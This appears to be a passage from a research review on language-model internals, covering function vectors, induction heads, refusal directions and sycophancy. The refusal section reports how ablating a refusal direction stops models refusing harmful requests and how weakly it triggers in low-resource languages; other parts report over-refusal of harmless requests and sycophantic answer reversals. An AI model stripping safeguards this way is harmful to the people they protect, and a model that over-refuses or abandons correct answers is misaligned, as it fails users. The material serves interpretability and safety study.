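They first ran the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses most of what is particular to each. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that *hot* might come with *small* and *big* with *cold*. On these shuffled prompts they replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average:

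effect of a head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, nothing replaced)

They repeated this for every head, averaged each head's effects over many tasks, and kept the ten heads with the largest averages. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. They tested this vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

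Given a single word without examples, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5 percent of the time across six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals. Adding the function vector raised its accuracy to 57.5 percent. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures count only the words that each model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. Averaging the whole residual stream instead of the ten heads yielded only 9.5 percent accuracy in GPT-J.

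The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed *The word "daily" means* with *every day*, but with the English-to-French vector it wrote *tous les jours*. On a similar sentence, the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

A function vector seems to do more than make a class of words, such as the names of capitals, more likely. In the logit lens, the capitals vector does most strongly favor *Moscow*, *Bangkok* and *Paris*. But a new vector built to favor the same top 100 words as the antonym vector reached 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. Function vectors also lose most of their effect in late layers, which suggests that they start a computation in the layers that follow. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) adds that they mostly redirect abilities the model already has. Across 12 tasks, vectors tended to work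 better where the model was already more accurate without them (r between 0.72 and 0.87 in the six models tested).

A function vector also contains information about the language and format of the examples it was extracted from. Todd and colleagues considered their vectors robust because they still got 40 percent accuracy without examples on 20 other prompt layouts. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) instead varied the format from which they extracted the vectors. In models of up to 72 billion parameters, the antonym vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. They also added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in *salty*. The vector from English open-ended examples raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings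 of French antonyms more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. Vectors from these heads raised *sweet* by 35 to 54 points regardless of the format, although they generally steered less strongly than function vectors when the formats matched. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. Activation patching picked out the function vector heads even when it was done between formats. The model therefore contains a more abstract version of "antonym", but it seems to rely mainly on the version tied to the format when it learns from examples.

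### Which heads drive few-shot accuracy

By 2024 there were two candidate explanations of in-context learning, each with experimental support. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, a family of open research models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave each head an induction score, based on repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, based on the shuffled prompts. They classified the top 2 percent of heads by each score as induction heads and function vector heads, respectively.

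In seven of the models no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function vector scores. An experiment that removes one kind of head can therefore easily remove some of the function of the other kind.

The researchers did not account for this problem in their first round of ablations. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of the heads with their averages, then measured accuracy with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than ablating random heads.

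The second round of ablations removed heads with high induction scores but spared the top 2 percent of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally. Much of the effect that earlier ablations attributed to induction heads probably came from heads that performed both functions to some degree.

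### How the measure affected the conclusion

When Yin and Steinhardt scored the same ablations by the token-loss difference, the order reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that induction heads drive the token-loss difference in small models, but it was a mistake to infer from the shared name "in-context learning" that induction heads also drive few-shot learning.

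Part of the problem is that the token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference is unchanged. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a pattern close to this in models of 3 billion parameters. After the first stretch of text, the damage from removing function vector heads stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In their standard model, removing function vector heads hurt prediction more, even late in the text, but removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more.

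Kapl and colleagues also trained two unusual models, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers and one that runs the same block of layers twice. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three models, but induction heads mattered more in the two unusual models than in the standard one. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore depends partly on the architecture.

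How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on synthetic token sequences that a model can predict only from earlier tokens in the sequence. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but performed much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

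### Do function vector heads need induction heads first?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

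Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction is a stepping stone, with a model learning this simple mechanism first and later converting some of its induction heads to a more effective mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction while also acting as function vector heads, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt thought this less likely because removing function vector heads without strong induction scores still hurt performance a lot. But observing heads change during training cannot show that the early stage was necessary, so they proposed testing what happens to function vector heads if induction heads never form.

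Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that test. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, which they called Hapax, they left out the loss at every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition. These tokens, 31.7 percent of the total, stayed in the input. Hapax's accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66 percent lower than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever got an induction score above 80 percent, compared with 12 in the normal model. Leaving out the loss at the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so the choice of tokens caused the drop.

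Hapax learned from examples about as well as the normal model. On 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, Hapax averaged 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6 percent. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded these cases, Hapax scored 22.1 percent and the normal model 15.1 percent. Function vector heads still formed in Hapax and still mattered for its accuracy.

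This is good evidence that the sudden rise of induction heads is not a precondition for few-shot learning. It does not rule out a weaker version of the stepping-stone idea, because Hapax kept some ability to match patterns. Both models performed poorly on many of the tasks. The main result comes from one training run of each model, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

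The same experiment showed that the token-loss difference had mostly been measuring copying. The difference jumped in the normal model and got worse over training in Hapax, even though the two models had similar few-shot accuracy. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only at positions where copying could not help, the jump disappeared from the normal model too.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite. They mixed short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks like those Todd and colleagues used. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative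 drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. A head can thus show the induction pattern more strongly without the model depending on it more. The noticeable damage from these ablations is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter more in small models.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

A model that learns from examples in its prompt can be misled when they are wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 examples. Some prompts had permuted labels, so that every positive sentence was labelled *negative* and every negative one *positive*. With 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that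 the examples suggested, so it was imitating them rather than getting confused.

In GPT-J, the logit lens showed similar accuracy with correct and incorrect examples up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. The researchers called the fall "overthinking", because the model would have done better if it had stopped earlier. They found the same pattern in all 11 models they tested, including three with instruction tuning.

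They then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16. With permuted labels, the full model got 37.4 percent right. Removing the late attention heads raised this to 47.6 percent, while removing the late MLPs raised it only to 38.0. This pointed to heads that bring information over from the examples. (In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late heads did not help.)

The team looked for heads that resemble induction heads but match on meaning. In a toy task, the prompt labels *tomato*, *garlic* and *kale* as *sport* and ends with *beet*. A "false induction head" attends from *beet* to the labels of the other vegetables and makes *sport* more likely. The team scored GPT-J's heads for this attention pattern on the toy task alone and ablated the top five. Across 14 real datasets, ablating them closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples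 and prompts with incorrect ones, and accuracy dropped little when the examples were correct. Ablating five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the top five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one. For random sets of five heads, this difference averaged about zero.

Five heads found on one artificial task thus affected many real ones. This is a strong result, but most of the gap remained. When only half of the labels were wrong, ablation closed 15 percent of it on average. Halawi and colleagues ablated the heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can also damage a model in unrelated ways. A consistent swap of labels could also amount to an instruction to use the swapped labels, and following it would then not really be an error. They tested a related possibility by replacing *positive* and *negative* with *A* and *B*. The early layers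 then no longer gave better-than-chance answers, so the usual meaning of the labels matters. A mistaken user also puts a wrong answer into the prompt, but the heads that carry a user's opinion are not induction heads.

False induction heads are consistent with the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had seen in their large model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise describes the example-reading heads as induction heads that match on the class of an item. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a mechanism that falls between copying tokens, as induction heads do, and carrying a task, as function vectors do. Its test task is addition in which every answer in the examples is one too high. Path patching identified a group of heads arranged much like an induction circuit, but at the equals sign they write the operation "add one" rather than a token from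 the prompt.

Heads that respond to the task can work against the right answer even when all the examples are correct. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled *A* or *B* by a hidden rule, such as *A* if the sum is above 7. Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, a slightly different criterion from the one Todd and colleagues used. Wang then used patching to separate these heads into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which suppress it.

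On 500 new prompts per setting, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. But the models were weak at these tasks. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 percent, where guessing gives about 50. In that case, removing the writers lowered the right label's average log-probability advantage by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. An experimenter who ablated the whole group together would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant. A group's role can also change with the task. One group suppressed the right answer on a number rule but supported it on antonyms.

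## Refusal: one direction or several

Adding a function vector can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't call for. In 2024 researchers reported that a single vector has a similarly broad effect on refusal, a behavior that companies train into chat models. These models refuse to help with crimes or weapons, but they also refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure this over-refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) cites earlier work that attributes over-refusal to lexical shortcuts, in which a word such as *kill* triggers a refusal whatever the rest of the sentence means. But a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model classified the request as harmful or classified it as harmless and refused anyway.

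### An average direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they recorded residual stream vectors on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean of x over harmful instructions) − (mean of x over harmless instructions)

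Here x is the vector at a given layer and token. If the two averages were (3, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 4), r would be (2, 0, 1). Researchers call r the difference-in-means direction, and it captures whatever differs consistently between the two groups.

The chat format adds a few marker tokens between the user's request and the reply, and the team took x from these tokens. Each combination of layer and marker token gives a different candidate for r. The team used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that affected refusal most while changing other behavior little.

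To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, they removed the component along r from the activations and gave the models 100 other harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before the change, but refused far fewer after it. To test whether the direction is sufficient, they added r while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

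Few findings in this field hold across so many models. But the direction may represent more than refusal, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets and could also differ in topic or style. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the direction from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 also lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8 percent.

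### Recognizing harm and refusing

In the yoga reply, the added vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may only have started a refusal that the model then supplied a reason for. Subtracting averages cannot distinguish these explanations, because the models refused nearly all harmful instructions and answered nearly all harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations on these exceptions with two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. The exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but closer to the cluster that matched the model's response at the last token of the whole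 prompt, after the markers. In the cases of over-refusal, the network had thus represented the request as harmless but still refused it.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this test could not tell them apart. The team then designed a question that the two directions should affect differently. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

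This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, since a tendency to refuse would not produce "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by promoting whichever words express refusal in the context. The results for a request about making a bomb fit that explanation. The model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No", although the request was no less harmful.

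A later replication had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of judgments in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23 percent in one experiment but none in a stricter one that matched the strength of the added vector and included a random-direction control.

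Other evidence also suggests that models can represent harm without refusing. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests with a linear probe in 12 models from four families. These included base models, which have had no assistant training, and models modified to remove refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged in models retrained to accept harmful requests. When they used the signal as a detector on prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful requests.

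Harmfulness may not be a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracked harmfulness directions for several categories during the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open research model. They did not converge to a single direction, although they occupied a shared region with some structure.

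### Searching for other refusal directions

Averaging yields one direction per layer and position, so it cannot show whether other directions would work equally well. To find others, Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent so that adding it would cause refusals of harmless requests, and removing it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the averaged ones or better, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the new direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 56.7 percent, while removing the averaged one lowered it to 52.8 percent.

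They then searched for whole regions of such directions. They optimized a set of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N so that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

would affect refusal. Negative weights are excluded because they would work against it. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the vectors they sampled from the cone worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

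Even perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. Removing one leaves the other unchanged in the same layer, but later layers may compute the second from the first. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore call two directions independent only if removing one does not change how strongly the activations point along the other in any layer.

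Several directions approximately met this standard and affected refusal more than random ones, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. Removing several of them together from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not produce this larger effect, which suggests that the independent directions affect refusal in different ways.

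As with other steering results, the model might not normally use these directions. The team partly addressed this by showing that changing only the prompt text could weaken activity along one independent direction. But they trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the averaged direction. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

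### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts of the relevant kind and 32 benign ones for each direction. Six kinds involved safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests beyond the model's abilities or requests that treat it as human, two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last was over-refusal.

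The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions in Gemma was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety and policy directions resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests. The cosines alone are weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, even though two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts, and subtracting one average from two others creates an overlap by itself. If all three averages were perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of exactly 0.5.

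Joad and colleagues tested interventions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusals to between 92 and 100 percent on both groups. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly except with the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 65 percent in Llama and left refusals at about half in Qwen.

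When a model refuses almost everything, any differences between directions are hard to see, so the team also tried weaker doses. They found much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts, although the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually. The refusals differed more in their wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being a person, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several policy directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

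Removing a direction revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply and refusals of benign ones fell toward zero. But the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and human-directed requests. The safety direction therefore explains only part of why the models decline these requests.

In a second removal test, Joad and colleagues used one pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 70 to 87 percent of the refusals, depending on the model. In Gemma, removing any single-category direction stopped at most about 14 percent, and removing the general safety direction stopped only 1.8 percent. These small effects are hard to reconcile with the collapse in the first test. The size of a removal effect evidently depends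 a lot on the prompts used to compute and test the direction.

Sparse autoencoders gave some idea of what the directions have in common. For each kind of non-compliance, the team found the features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of features that responded to harmful requests and prohibited content recurred across many kinds. Many other features appeared in only one or a few kinds and corresponded to more specific patterns, such as legal disclaimers or terse replies. Adding the average direction of ten such features to Gemma raised refusals much as the original directions had. In Llama, it sometimes made the model refuse a larger share of benign prompts than harmful ones. With the features for crime, for example, Llama refused 98 percent of benign prompts and 59 percent of harmful ones, so these features do not simply make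 the model more sensitive to harm.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) avoided the problem of shared benign prompts by using minimal pairs. For ambiguity, they compared *When did the film Casino Royale come out?* with a version that specifies the 2006 film. They built similar pairs for harmful requests and for questions beyond the model's knowledge. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction for one reason to decline also changed how often the model declined for the other reasons, while random vectors had no effect. This is evidence that the directions share a component that doesn't come from reusing the same benign prompts. Directions from minimal pairs also had consistently larger effects than directions from separately collected datasets, probably because minimal pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences.

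### How both descriptions can be right

A simplified example shows how adding different directions could have the same effect while removing one has different effects. Suppose c is a shared component that promotes refusal, s is specific to safety and t is specific to incomplete requests. Let the three be perpendicular and of length 1. Then

safety direction = c + s
incomplete-request direction = c + t

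The cosine between the two is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Adding either one adds the whole of c, so either can cause a refusal. If we remove the safety direction from an activation c + s, nothing remains. If we remove it from c + t, the result is

c + t − (c + s)/2 = c/2 + t − s/2

Half of the shared component and all of t remain, which may be enough to produce some refusals. This matches the pattern Joad and colleagues found, although nobody has shown that real models combine the parts this simply.

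Explaining the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues requires a further assumption. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when the sum of several signals exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces signals of 4 and 3 along two independent directions. The total is 7, so the model refuses. Removing either signal brings the total below 5 and stops the refusal, while increasing either one enough can cause a refusal on its own. Each direction would then pass the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, though neither is the only one that affects refusal.

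### What refusal depends on in different model families

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it could base refusal on the harm signal alone or on a broader moral assessment. Reblitz-Richardson compared these possibilities in four open models. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between the two requests in each pair, but only along a chosen number of directions that carry moral content.

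With one direction, the limited patch reproduced 5 percent of the full patch's effect on moral judgment and 3 percent of its effect on refusal. With 16 directions, it reproduced 66 percent of the effect on judgment but 24 percent of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. So OLMo's refusal seems to depend more on harm than on the wider moral content that affects its judgments, and about three quarters of the signal that drives refusal lies outside the moral directions. However, the sample was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for one measure of the difference between judgment and refusal included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17 percent of even the most harmful requests in a related test, so there was little refusal to explain.

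Llama 3.1 8B gave a different result. At a comparable depth, the limited patch reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while harm alone reproduced 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while removing random directions barely changed it. Removing OLMo's refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 75 to 73 percent. Qwen2.5 7B's results were in between, but 19 pairs were too few to be conclusive. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, there is only a correlation between the refusal and harm directions. Its decision also depends on what it writes before answering. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described a benign request as harmful, the model refused all 7 requests tested.

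OLMo's developers released snapshots from its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also check when the refusal direction appears. The same comparison of harmful and harmless prompts in the base model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the one in the finished chat model. That is above chance but suggests that assistant training largely created the later direction. The moral directions had formed before assistant training, which then rotated them by about 40 degrees. Joad and colleagues cite a seemingly conflicting 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that base models already refuse a fair amount and that refusal directions from chat models work in them too. Assistant training may have added a new signal that draws on an existing ability to decline.

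### Whether the direction carries over between languages

Chat models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 3.5 percent in German and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Yet removing a refusal direction computed from English sharply reduced refusals in all the languages where models normally refuse. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well, and directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

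If the refusal direction is the same across languages, the weakness may lie in what triggers it. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages. The harmful requests that models answered lay between the clusters. This explanation does not account for every language. On their separation score, where 1 is perfect, Llama scored 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, yet it refused far less often in Yoruba than in German.

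Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25, 88 and 92 percent of harmful requests in these languages, respectively. Since compliance in Bashkir and Tajik had little room to rise, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

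effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction had a strong effect in all three languages. Removing the Belarusian direction also worked well in English and Tajik but had only a small effect in Bashkir (0.13). Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction did not work reliably in any language, including their own. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88 to 72 percent, an effect of −1.3.

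The likely explanation is that researchers compute the direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the model answers nearly all harmful requests in Bashkir, that difference reflects little of its refusal behavior. The study used one model and machine translations, which Ivanova, who is not a native speaker, checked through related languages. Still, it narrows the claim of universality to languages in which the model already refuses fairly often.

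In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) separated harm from refusal across languages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harm directions for five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the English one. The change that accompanied refusal occurred mostly in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. This suggests that the model detects harm in all six languages, but that this detection leads to refusal less reliably in some.

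Adding the harm direction in a single pass through the network had no lasting effect, because the change faded within about two layers. When Kompella and Mahajan added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of benign requests. Adding a random direction instead made it refuse about 13 percent of those harmful requests. Adding the late refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals, although they tried it on only five cases.

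They also traced which components produce the refusal in the last layer. One group of MLPs promoted refusal, while the attention heads suppressed it. Halving the heads' output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had answered before, and only slightly worsened its general text prediction. Late MLPs and attention heads had similarly opposing effects in Qwen3-30B, an unrelated model, but changing them affected its refusals less. Kompella and Mahajan used a version of Qwen that does not reason before answering, so it is unclear whether refusal in other reasoning models also builds up over many tokens.

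## Sycophancy: how a user's opinion changes the answer

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviors that may have different causes. Perez and colleagues were among the first to measure it, in 2022. They tested models on questions that other language models had written and found that larger models sided with the user more often. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Perez and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can strengthen this tendency. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer.

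In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. The assistants judged a text more favorably when the user liked it, gave the answer the user had suggested, dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and repeated the user's mistakes. Later work also covered direct flattery and what *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes as social sycophancy, in which a model goes too far to preserve the user's self-image.

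*BASIL* (2025) points out that a changed answer is not always sycophantic, because the user's statement may be valid evidence. The results of Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, partly fit this. Llama 3.1 8B adopted a user's wrong suggestion on 73 percent of the questions it had already gotten wrong, but on 51 percent of those it had gotten right. Relying on a user's suggestion is more reasonable when the model lacks the answer, so most tracing experiments use only questions that the model answers correctly without a user's opinion in the prompt.

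### From layers to attention heads

Researchers first looked for the depth at which the user's answer takes the lead. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7 percent of the time on average. The experimenters then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and rescaled the logits of the four options at each layer:

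score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

If the logits for A to D are 1, 5, 4 and 1, B scores 1 and C scores 0.75. In the early layers, neither the correct option nor the user's option had a clear lead. The scores diverged between layers 16 and 19, and after that the user's option dominated.

The paper's curves show that when the prompt contained an opinion, the correct answer never built up a strong lead for later layers to override. The curves therefore don't fit well with the paper's description of this as an override of learned knowledge. The patching experiment adds little evidence, because the experimenters patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer, where the copied vector already contains the answer.

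Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller components involved in sycophancy in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers and Llama 51.7 percent. The team trained probes to recognize these reversals from the residual stream, the MLPs and individual attention heads, then steered the models away from the directions the probes had learned.

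The residual stream probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy in Gemma, but steering along its direction left the reversal rate at 41.2 percent. Steering a few heads in the middle layers lowered the rate to 34.4 percent in Gemma and 25.0 percent in Llama. Steering along random directions in the heads also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7 percent, so part of the effect in Llama did not depend on the specific directions used. On a second set of questions, steering Llama worked no better than a system prompt telling it to stay truthful.

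One of the steered replies shows that Gemma can apologize without giving in. Gemma had first said, correctly, that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. When the user challenged this, the unmodified model apologized and reversed its answer. The steered model also apologized and told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me", but it kept the right answer.

### Heads that respond to false statements

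*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) proposed that sycophancy and lying share attention heads. Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states the right one, and ranked the heads by how much their output differed. Pandey also ranked the heads using true and false statements with no user opinion. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 percent of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both. When Pandey used path patching on that model, the connections between heads also had very similar effects in the two tasks (r = 0.993).

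Silencing these heads raised Gemma's sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed (69 to 70 percent). The heads therefore seem to reduce the model's agreement with wrong opinions rather than cause it. Pandey concludes that models agree with users even when they detect the error.

The experiments do not fully establish this. The signal is an average over many prompts, and on most of them Gemma's answer did not follow the user's opinion, so the signal may be weaker in the cases where it did. The unchanged accuracy shows that Gemma can judge isolated statements without these heads. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, silencing the heads did not have the expected effect, although patching them restored the original behavior. Pandey attributes the missing effect to other components that do the same work.

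Both prompts in each of Pandey's pairs also contain an opinion, and they differ only in whether that opinion is true. The comparison can therefore miss attention heads that carry an opinion, true or false, to the position where the model answers.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

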